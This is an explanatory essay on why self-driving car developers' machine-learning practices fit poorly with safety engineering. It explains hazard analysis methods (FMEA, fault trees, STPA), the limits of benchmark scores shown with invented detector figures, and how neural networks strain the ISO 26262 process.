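# The gap between machine-learning culture and safety engineering in self-driving car development

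## What are hazard analysis, dependability and safety culture?

A self-driving car has an automated driving system that does all the driving within set limits of road, speed and weather. The term also covers test vehicles with a human monitor on board. Much of the software in these cars consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. The machine-learning teams that train and evaluate these components mostly have backgrounds in computer science or robotics. Aircraft, railways and conventional car electronics come from an older tradition, safety engineering. Safety engineering means identifying how a whole system could cause harm, and designing, testing and operating it to keep that risk acceptable.

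Critics argue that self-driving developers have adopted too little from safety engineering. Its main ideas are decades older than the self-driving car, and many of them were responses to serious accidents.

### Missiles, aircraft and reactors

In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2003) dates most rigorous safety engineering to the years after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people, including 3,822 pilots. The Air Force blamed most of these accidents on pilot error. Many flight engineers disagreed and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, just as they built in performance and structural integrity.

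Accidents with ballistic missiles settled the argument because they could not be blamed on pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one case, the problem was the counterweights of the silo's elevator. The designers had planned for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for launch, but had not considered that if it wasn't launched, a crew would have to lower it, still full of fuel, to drain it. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped.

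Investigators traced many of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Each designer and manager had looked after the safety of his own part, and problems between the parts went unnoticed. Engineers usually responded with what they called "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating an accident, removing its cause, and writing the lesson into a standard. This works well for preventing repeat accidents, but it requires an accident to happen first, which the Department of Defense found unacceptable where nuclear weapons were involved.

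The alternative, system safety, was to look for hazards before any accident happened. The Air Force published its first specification for this in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety programme. A military standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. NASA adopted much of the approach after the 1967 Apollo fire, which killed three astronauts.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with learned components, gives the example of a delivery robot that is going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. Most of the time nothing comes of it, since nobody is in the way. Hazard analysis is a structured search, begun before release, for such states, their causes and the requirements that would control them. Safety engineers want it early because,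 by Leveson's figure, 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety fall in the first phases of a project. (The figure comes from a 1980 book, so it is better evidence about hardware than about modern software.)

System safety also treats safety as a property of the whole system. *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), which Leveson wrote for a NASA magazine, gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Every component worked as specified, but there was a problem in how the sensors in the landing legs interacted with the software that controlled when the descent engines shut down. Checking each part's reliability, meaning the probability that it meets its specification over time, would not have revealed the problem.

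Other industries took different approaches. Makers of commercial aircraft trace hazards to components and give each component a reliability target, so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's failure rate. They also rely on fly-fix-fly, which suits them because their designs change slowly. Nuclear engineers use several independent barriers and calculate a very low probability that all of them fail together. That calculation assumes statistical independence, and Leveson notes that the assumption no longer holds when software replaces physical devices. Self-driving cars seem more like the missiles, with complex designs and unproven technology, although their developers can test far more than a missile programme could. System safety is still practised today. Leveson (2026) reports in *Safety-III* that many industries, aviation in particular, use a systems approach to reduce accident rates.

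### Faults, errors and failures

Computer engineers developed their own vocabulary, centred on dependability. The standard account is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004 after more than two decades of committee work. The paper defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that others can justifiably trust. Dependability covers reliability, availability, safety and related properties. Safety means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

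In this account, failure, error and fault have separate meanings, though people mix them up in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or presumed cause of an error.

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector has learned from images in which almost nobody carries a large object. The resulting blind spot is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When a man crosses the road with a mattress on his head and the car's list of nearby objects contains no pedestrian, the omission is an error. The error goes no further if radar still registers something solid and the car brakes, but if the car drives on without yielding, it has failed. The same chain links components inside the car, since a failure of the detector is a fault for any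 software that depends on it.

A system can also fail while fully meeting its specification. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, and they add that people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences. The Atlas elevator is an example of this kind of failure.

They sort the ways of achieving dependability into four groups:

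- Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system in the first place. A developer might write exact rules for labelling a child on a scooter, so that the people who label the images do not teach the detector two conflicting answers.
- Fault tolerance avoids failures even though faults are present. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an example from that company's driverless taxis: a separate onboard layer checks every path that the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a layer is a runtime monitor.
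- Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults. Engineers might replay a near miss in simulation, find out why the car braked late, correct the software, and rerun the older tests to make sure that the correction has broken nothing else.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults a system has, how often they will show and with what consequences. Before starting a night service, a team might estimate how often the detector will miss a person in dark clothing, how many of those misses the rest of the car will catch, and how badly the remaining ones could end.

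None of the four is enough alone. Fault tolerance, for instance, depends on a backup that doesn't share the faults of the system it backs up. Waymo describes its monitor as AI-based, so the monitor's usefulness depends partly on how often it makes the same mistakes as the main driving software.

Qualitative fault forecasting, which includes much of hazard analysis, identifies and ranks the ways a system could fail. Quantitative fault forecasting estimates how likely those failures are. Safety engineering had no complete method for the quantitative form even before learned components, which may well make the problem worse. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that specialists considered some probabilistic evaluations unfeasible or uninformative, including those of safety with respect to accidental development faults, or honest mistakes in design.

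### Safety culture and safety cases

Safety methods do little good in an organisation that ignores their results. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) described it as "attitudinal as well as structural". The structural side includes an operator's policy of putting safety above production and project schedules where they conflict, clear lines of authority and, in large organisations, an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety practice and reports to senior management. Because the advisory group expected most readers to answer "But this is what we do already", it attached a long set of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. A company's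 safety management system is its set of standing procedures for finding, assigning, controlling and reviewing risks.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The United Nations rules of June 2026 for driverless cars are based on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

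### How a self-driving car works

The classical design is a pipeline, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes each stage. For example, a car might come up behind a cyclist, with a parked van ahead of both.

Sensing comes first. On a Waymo car, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog or dust. Perception turns these signals into objects with positions and velocities, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving at 5 metres a second. Prediction forecasts what each object will do over the next several seconds, for example that the cyclist will swing out to pass a van. Planning chooses a path, perhaps slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Control converts that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The car repeats these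 steps as the scene changes, within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system.

Separate modules are easier to debug and replace, but they sometimes fit together badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module may keep improving on detection measures that are only weakly related to planning. Missing a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb can lower the score by the same amount as missing one behind a fence.

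Developers have therefore moved towards end-to-end designs, in which they train the stages together around the final driving behaviour. Tesla scrapped its older code for such a design, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people greatly exaggerate the difference between the two companies' systems when they picture Waymo's as a collection of handwritten rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with one part that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and another that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A third part predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trains the whole model end to end but keeps explicit objects and road features inside it, partly so that the separate monitor can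 check them.

### Training and scoring a learned component

Take the pedestrian detector again. People label a large set of images, marking each pedestrian. The detector is a mathematical function f with a very large number of adjustable values, written θ. For each image x and correct label y, a loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. Training adjusts θ in small steps to make the average loss over all n training images as low as possible:

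average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Engineers train a model to recognise pedestrians using labelled examples instead of a written specification of what a pedestrian is. This is one reason the Carnegie Mellon chapter advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system accordingly.

A detector could do well on its training images by memorising them, so the team sets aside other images, called held-out data, and scores the finished detector on those. Two common scores are recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reported pedestrians that are real. If the held-out images resemble what the car will meet on the road, the scores are a fair estimate of the detector's average performance there.

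Measures such as recall are still averages, though. If 50 of the 100,000 pedestrians in the held-out data use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all 50 loses only 0.05 percentage points of recall. Machine-learning teams know this problem well, and *Safety* recommends the common remedy of building separate test sets for the rare cases that somebody has thought of.

Teams can train and score path planning in a similar way, by comparing the software's choice with what a human driver did. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Another learned model, which the company calls the Critic, searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Engineers then generate better alternatives as new training data, retrain the software, and test it again. This cycle is mostly what Avižienis and colleagues call fault removal.

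### What the critics claim

The claim of a gap between machine-learning culture and safety engineering is about habits, methods and authority inside development groups. It concerns whether engineers routinely ask how the whole car could hurt someone or mostly ask how to raise a score. It also concerns whether anyone carries out a hazard analysis and a fault forecast before release, whether the results change the design, and whether someone who finds an uncontrolled hazard has the power to stop a release or a test drive.

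Researchers who work on both machine learning and safety engineering offer some support for the claim that there is a gap between the two cultures. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write that developers of software products with learned components rarely adopt established hazard analysis methods. Theirs is a position paper that covers such products in general and argues for its own remedy. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) surveyed publications, which are only indirect evidence of what companies do, and concluded that machine-learning and software-engineering researchers tend to ignore the effect of machine learning on safety.

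The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues separates faults that people introduce maliciously or by accident from faults that arise because people lack the competence for the job they have taken on. They extend the idea to whole organisations. Their example is a failed $1.5 billion project to replace the ageing US air traffic control system, and they attribute the failure to a lack of organisational competence. A gap between machine-learning culture and safety engineering likewise does not imply that machine-learning researchers are careless. A company can hire excellent and conscientious people and still have nobody whose job is to forecast faults, or nobody with the standing to act on the forecast.

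The claim also may not hold equally for every developer. Waymo uses the language of safety engineering when it writes that it puts an improved version of its driving software on the road only after its safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk". But this is the company's description of itself, and it doesn't specify who inside the company can block a release.

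## How does a hazard analysis differ from a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test examples, and the score is the share a model gets right, or a similar average. A hazard analysis produces a list of hazards, causes and requirements. Engineers can build the list by starting from a part that might fail, an accident they want to prevent, or the decisions that control the system, and there is a different method for each.

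### From a part to its consequences

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of every component and every way it could fail, called its failure modes. For each mode, the analyst traces the effect on the component, the parts around it, and then the whole system. The analyst also notes how to detect the failure, what already compensates for it, and which design change would remove it. NASA's guide to using FMEA on software also advises analysts to write down every assumption so that colleagues can correct the wrong ones.

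*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure of either amplifier stopped the system, the risk would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90 percent of the failures leave an amplifier "open", and the other one can then do the work alone. The remaining 10 percent are short circuits and a mix of rarer modes that the analyst cautiously treats as critical. Counting only those, the risk is 2 in 10,000.

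A car's pedestrian detector has failure modes too. It might miss a person, report the wrong position for them, report somebody who isn't there, or detect a person half a second late. In the last case, the local effect is a late entry in the car's list of nearby objects. At the next level, the planning software keeps the car at the same speed for that half second. The end effect at 30 mph is that the car travels another 6.7 metres before it starts to brake, and whether that matters depends on the street.

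FMEA is slow and considers one fault at a time. According to NASA's guide, the result also depends on how well the analyst knows the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a project team can end up filling in the forms without doing the analysis.

### From an accident back to its causes

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards. Each event in the tree has its immediate causes below it, joined by a gate. Under an OR gate any one of the causes is enough, and under an AND gate all of them have to occur together. The analyst continues down to basic events, such as the failure of a single valve.

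Suppose the top event is that a car does not brake for a person crossing ahead. Either the brakes fail, or nothing commands them to brake. The second branch requires misses by both the driving software and the runtime monitor that checks it. The tree therefore has two "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. One is a brake failure alone, and the other is the two misses together.

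To estimate the risk, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds up the results. With invented figures, say that the brakes fail in 1 encounter in 10 million, the software misses 1 person in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 100:

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000

Almost all of that comes from the two misses, so a better brake would hardly help. In other analyses too, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic events contribute significantly to the total.

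The multiplication assumes the two misses are independent. If the monitor learned from the same images as the driving software, it might miss half the people the software misses, and the risk would rise to about 1 in 2,000. Safety engineers call this a common cause and look for it wherever the events in a cut set have similar characteristics.

A fault tree covers one top event, and only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. Even so, Stamatelatos and colleagues report that just three trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman missile, a complex system. They also report that early in the Apollo programme, a calculation of the chance of bringing astronauts back safely gave an unacceptably low answer, which discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

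### From control to a requirement

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to address accidents in which no component fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 mph at night along a street with parked vehicles, and a wheelchair user comes out from behind a parked van into its lane.

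The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, in this case death or injury. The analyst has to state each hazard for the whole system, such as "the car is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance". "The detector misses a wheelchair user" describes only a part, so Leveson and Thomas would class it as a possible cause. The analyst then turns each hazard into a safety constraint. The hazard about stopping distance becomes: the car must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone who is in its path or may enter it.

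In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller issues commands, receives feedback, and has a "process model", a representation of the thing it controls. The driving software commands the brakes and receives feedback from the sensors, and its process model includes the list of nearby objects. Higher up, the diagram might include the staff who decide which streets the car may use and how fast it may drive.

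A process model that doesn't match reality can be dangerous even when all the equipment works. One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

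The third step is to list the unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas say that a command can be unsafe in only four ways, and for the car's brakes these might be:

- The software does not command braking when a wheelchair user is entering the lane.
- It commands hard braking when the lane is clear and a lorry is close behind.
- It commands braking too late, when the wheelchair user is already within the stopping distance.
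- It stops braking too soon, while the wheelchair user is still in the lane.

Each entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe and link it to a hazard. The lorry example would need a second hazard covering traffic behind the car. The analyst lists unsafe commands even if the car has a backup that might prevent the harm, because the backup might fail.

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. The car might brake late because the training images contained few wheelchair users, so the detector needs several more camera frames before it reports one. Or the detector may report the wheelchair at once but label it as a stationary object, so the prediction software forecasts no movement. The van may also block the view until the last moment. Leveson and Thomas include cases where the command is right but the result is wrong, as when the car brakes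 on time but can't stop in time because the road is wet.

The analyst can now put a number on "too late". With speed v, delay t and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 30 mph, v is 13.4 metres per second. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs:

13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4²/(2 × 7) = 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 metres, or about 20 metres

This gives a perception requirement. At 30 mph on a dry road at night, the car must detect a wheelchair user who emerges from behind a parked vehicle from at least 20 metres away, and its brakes must take hold within half a second of the person coming into view. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the required distance rises to about 29 metres. A machine-learning team can turn a requirement like this into training data, metrics and monitors.

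Developers often lack this step from the car's behaviour to the detector's performance. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole system, while the proposed safety cases for perception cover only that component. They offer a template for an argument that connects the two. Other researchers have used STPA for the same purpose. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a project that used it to derive safety requirements for learned perception components.

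End-to-end driving software is harder to analyse because, according to *UniSTPA* (2025), traditional STPA treats it as a single black-box controller. An analyst can still list late braking as an unsafe action, but has little information for tracing its cause inside the system. *UniSTPA* proposes extending STPA to cover the separate modules and the stages of development. Repairs also create more work. If the team adds a monitor, the control structure changes, and Hong and colleagues have the analyst repeat the process on the new structure.

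### What an average leaves out

Suppose the team tests the same car's detector on a benchmark with 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom use wheelchairs. The figures are invented. The team hopes to replace version A of the detector with version B, a retrained model.

| | People | Missed by version A | Missed by version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 30 | 15 |
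| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Overall recall | | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Version A of the detector finds 99.5 percent of pedestrians, but it misses one in five wheelchair users, compared with one in 330 of everyone else. Wheelchair users are 1 percent of the pedestrians and 40 percent of those it misses. Version B has a higher overall score but misses one in four wheelchair users. A team that released whichever version scored higher would make the street more dangerous for wheelchair users, and the overall score would not show it.

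Plain recall also counts a person found at 8 metres the same as one found at 40, although a car travelling at 30 mph cannot stop within 8 metres. Some of the 80 wheelchair users whom version A found may therefore count as misses under the 20-metre requirement.

A hazard analysis can produce a requirement for the detector, but the team needs test data and a score to show whether the detector meets it. Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method", and it doesn't estimate how often the worst case will occur. Analysts can rank hazards by the severity of the losses, and the Carnegie Mellon chapter *Safety* suggests adding rough categories such as "likely" and "very unlikely". These rankings may be enough to decide what to fix first, but they don't forecast how many people a fleet of cars will injure.

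### Reliable parts in an unsafe car

Even a perfect benchmark score would not guarantee safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson writes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Parts can meet their specifications, and so count as reliable, without preventing an accident. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes work as designed. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing poison into the surrounding area. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if those parts fail into a harmless state.

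The handbook gives an example of an unsafe system in which every component worked as designed. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was in a poor position. An antenna was between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

The same thing could happen with the parked van. Suppose the specifications require the detector to report people within half a second of their coming into view, the planner to obey the speed limit and yield to anyone reported, and the brakes to slow the car at 7 m/s². All three meet their specifications, but the van hides the wheelchair user until the car is 12 metres away. The car travels 6.7 metres before braking begins, brakes over the remaining 5.3, and hits the person at about 23 mph.

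A better detector could not have prevented this collision. The braking distance alone is 12.8 metres, so the car would have hit the person even with no delay. It could have stopped in time if it had passed the van at 22 mph or less. This speed limit is a requirement on the planning software, and a team that looked only at detection scores would have no reason to write it.

Leveson goes further and argues that FMEA is not appropriate for safety analysis, and that fault trees are inadequate if they focus on component failure. Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many others, in less time and for less money. These claims come from the method's own developers, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. The older methods are also more flexible than the criticism suggests. An analyst can put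 "the van hides a person until 12 metres" into a fault tree, and *Safety* recommends alternating between forward and backward analysis. STPA's advantage may be that it prompts people to look for such cases.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that a system can be safe without any assurance of its AI component if a separate, simpler safety function prevents the harm.

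Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe criticises AI safety research for concentrating on the model itself, including its data, parameters and training objective. A training objective combines many risky situations into a single function without specifying any of them. For example, in the average loss that a detector minimises in training, the wheelchair user behind the van is at most one of n terms, and the 20 metres do not appear at all.

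Dobbe recommends that developers describe the whole process the AI is supposed to control and check four conditions. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the situation, the ability to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The car behind the van has working brakes, so it has the power to act. It cannot observe the person until they are 12 metres away, and if its model doesn't include the possibility that somebody might come out from behind a van, it has no reason to slow down.

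One of Dobbe's cases is the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was a driver-assistance feature, so the car was not fully self-driving. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that its design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe derives the constraint that such a system must either be able to detect predictable situations, such as a crossing truck, or be used only where a miss cannot create a hazard.

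In the chapter, Dobbe argues from cases and does not test whether teams that follow the advice build safer systems. Dobbe also says it would be naive to expect the strategies to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible and can fail in so many ways.

### Does slicing the test data do the same job?

Machine-learning engineers can reasonably reply that competent teams don't rely on one average. They divide the test data into slices, such as night scenes or wheelchair users, and score each slice separately. They also search driving logs for rare cases and add them to the training data. In the invented benchmark, scoring wheelchair users separately would have revealed the 80 percent recall.

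This reply is partly right. A hazard analysis is limited by the imagination of the people who do it, and *Safety* acknowledges that no technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. A search through millions of miles of logs may turn up hazards that nobody in a meeting would have suggested, such as a man with a mattress on his head. It also gives some idea of how often they occur.

But somebody has to think of a slice, collect the examples and label them before anyone can score it. Research on mobility aids shows how much work this can take. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an existing dataset with more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. To get outdoor images, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, recruited volunteers to use wheelchairs,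 canes and walkers. They defined nine categories, separating, for example, a person pushing an empty wheelchair from one pushing an occupied one, and then tested seven detection models. Companies may have much better datasets than these public ones.

Slices also get small quickly. The invented benchmark has only 100 wheelchair users, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent. If ten of the 100 appear at night, and two of those ten come out from behind a parked vehicle, the slice that matters most contains two people. Teams can collect or stage more examples, but not for every combination of road user, weather, lighting and obstruction. A hazard analysis gives them a reason to choose wheelchair users coming out from behind parked vehicles at night.

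A detector's score on one slice of its test data doesn't come with a pass mark. Whether 80 or 99 percent is acceptable depends on what the car does after a miss and at what distance a detection still counts. Some hazards also have no natural slice in the test data. The detector might find a wheelchair user in every image, and the car could still stop braking too soon or pass a van too fast.

Searching logs resembles the missile engineers' "fly-fix-fly" because an event has to happen before anyone can learn from it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a near miss on the road does far less harm than an accident in a missile silo, and engineers can vary the near miss in simulation to see what else might have happened. But they still need some idea of what to search for, and a car that passes a thousand vans at 30 mph without encountering anyone may log nothing that looks like a near miss.

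The two approaches differ less when a team picks its slices by asking how the car could hurt someone, sets the pass mark from the stopping distance, and changes the car's speed when the detector cannot meet that mark. That team is doing hazard analysis, even if it calls the work something else. A team that picks slices because the data are easy to get, or because the scores are low, may greatly improve its detector without ever considering the van.

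## Why do learned components fit badly into established safety processes?

Carmakers have a standard process for turning hazards into requirements and requirements into tests, set out in ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its software rules suit code that people write line by line, but neural networks don't meet several of the assumptions behind those rules.

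### The V in ISO 26262

The process begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could injure people (severity), how much of the time the car is in situations where it matters (exposure), and how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury (controllability). The three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is an ASIL D hazard, losing only the rear brakes is ASIL C, and losing the brake lights is usually ASIL B. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

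For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, which inherits the hazard's level, and then refine it in steps. For example, one goal might be that the car must slow down when the driver presses the brake pedal. That could lead to a requirement that the brake controller respond to any valid pedal signal within 50 milliseconds, and then to a requirement on the software unit that converts pedal position into brake pressure. On a diagram, these steps run down the left arm of a V, with the code at the bottom. The right arm goes back up through tests of each unit, of the units working together, and of the complete software, and each test checks the requirements at the same height on the left. The safety case depends on these links, which let an assessor trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to control.

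*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reduces the reasoning of ISO 26262 to the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The standard concentrates on that rigour rather than on measuring how often the software is wrong. It lists 83 methods, including coding rules, reviews and types of test, and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A machine-learning team instead measures the error rate of the finished component and judges its development methods mostly by that number.

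### Where a neural network breaks the V

The trouble starts with the requirements, at the top left. The requirement on the brake unit covers every possible pedal position, including those never tested, but nobody can write an equivalent requirement for "pedestrian". A rule such as "an upright figure on two legs" would leave out wheelchair users and children in pushchairs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, cite evidence that rules capture human categories like this one only partly, and that examples have to supply the rest. This need for examples is also the main argument for using machine learning here.

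Training images define the correct output only for themselves, so they are a poor substitute for the missing specification. Training doesn't count as verification either, since it fits the model to those same images. Salay and colleagues suggest writing partial specifications where possible. A rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, for example, lets the software discard any taller "pedestrian" it detects. This removes some false alarms, but it doesn't help the car find a person the detector has missed.

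The next problem is reviewing the design. ISO 26262 calls for reviewers to inspect the software and walk through its logic. A neural network consists of numbers, up to trillions of them in the largest models, and a reviewer could read them all without learning how the network handles wheelchairs. Salay and Czarnecki point out that because everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians, reviewers could spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, if they could read that logic.

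Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, is also a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. In hand-written software, an instruction such as "if the pedal sensor fails, use the backup" runs only when a test makes the sensor fail, so low coverage can reveal a missing test. A typical network puts every image through the same multiplications and additions, so one photograph of an empty road can run almost every line of code. Coverage of a pedestrian detector may therefore be close to 100 percent even if no test image contains a pedestrian.

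Finally, correcting one fault in a learned component can change its behavior elsewhere. When a programmer fixes the pedal unit, the rest of the code stays the same, and much of the earlier evidence about it still holds. When a team adds images of wheelchair users and retrains its detector, any of the network's values may change, and so may its performance on cyclists. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) calls this "Change Anything Change Everything". Salay and colleagues add that even training twice on the same images can produce networks that behave similarly but have very different structures. The team can rerun its tests on the new version, but it can't easily reuse parts of the old safety assessment.

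### How much of the standard still applies?

In 2017, Salay and colleagues checked whether each of the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 specified for individual software units made sense for a learned component. About 40 percent did not. One of these bans using the same variable name more than once, but a trained network has no variable names. Other techniques carried over unchanged, such as testing extreme inputs and injecting faults by breaking links in the network. Some, such as walk-throughs, would need adapting. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged belonged to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower.

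The 2018 follow-up looked separately at the effects of having no specification and of having software that people can't interpret. For each integrity level a, Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it doesn't. R(m, a) is the method's weight, which is 1 if the standard recommends it at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

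| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but software that people can't interpret | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, a combination the table doesn't cover. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement about which methods still work, and they don't measure how much safety each method provides. For example, losing a rule about variable names may not reduce safety in software that has no variable names to confuse. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard specify the purpose of each technique, such as making software clearer, so that developers could achieve that purpose by other means.

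Both analyses predate the second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, and ISO is now working on a third. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would adapt the software part to machine learning and would not appear before 2027. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on one of the drafts, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on 14 October 2026.

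Kuwajima and colleagues, who worked at the car-parts supplier DENSO, reached a similar conclusion. They say that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. The models lack robustness because an imperceptible change to an image can change the network's answer.

One proposed remedy is to treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as a large part of the design specification. For example, a team might decide in advance that 40 percent of the test images will show fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. It would also decide that the detector must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians by day and 85 percent at night. The tests could then be traced to stated requirements, although a hazard analysis would still have to supply the percentages.

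They also checked 366 measurements from a general software quality standard against the four missing properties, and found conflicts in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations. This rate is far lower than Salay's 40 percent because the quality standard covers matters such as usability and security, and most of its measurements work the same way whether or not the software contains a network.

Research on these problems was uneven too. Rabe, Milz and Mäder's *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* reviewed 52 papers published up to 2020, of which 32 covered training and checking models and nine covered specifying the conditions in which the software has to work.

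### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 would leave out an important kind of hazard even if the specification problem were solved and the detector's code ran perfectly. Its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when it is working as intended. The standard therefore doesn't cover a detector that overlooks a wheelchair user when no sensor is broken and the code has no errors.

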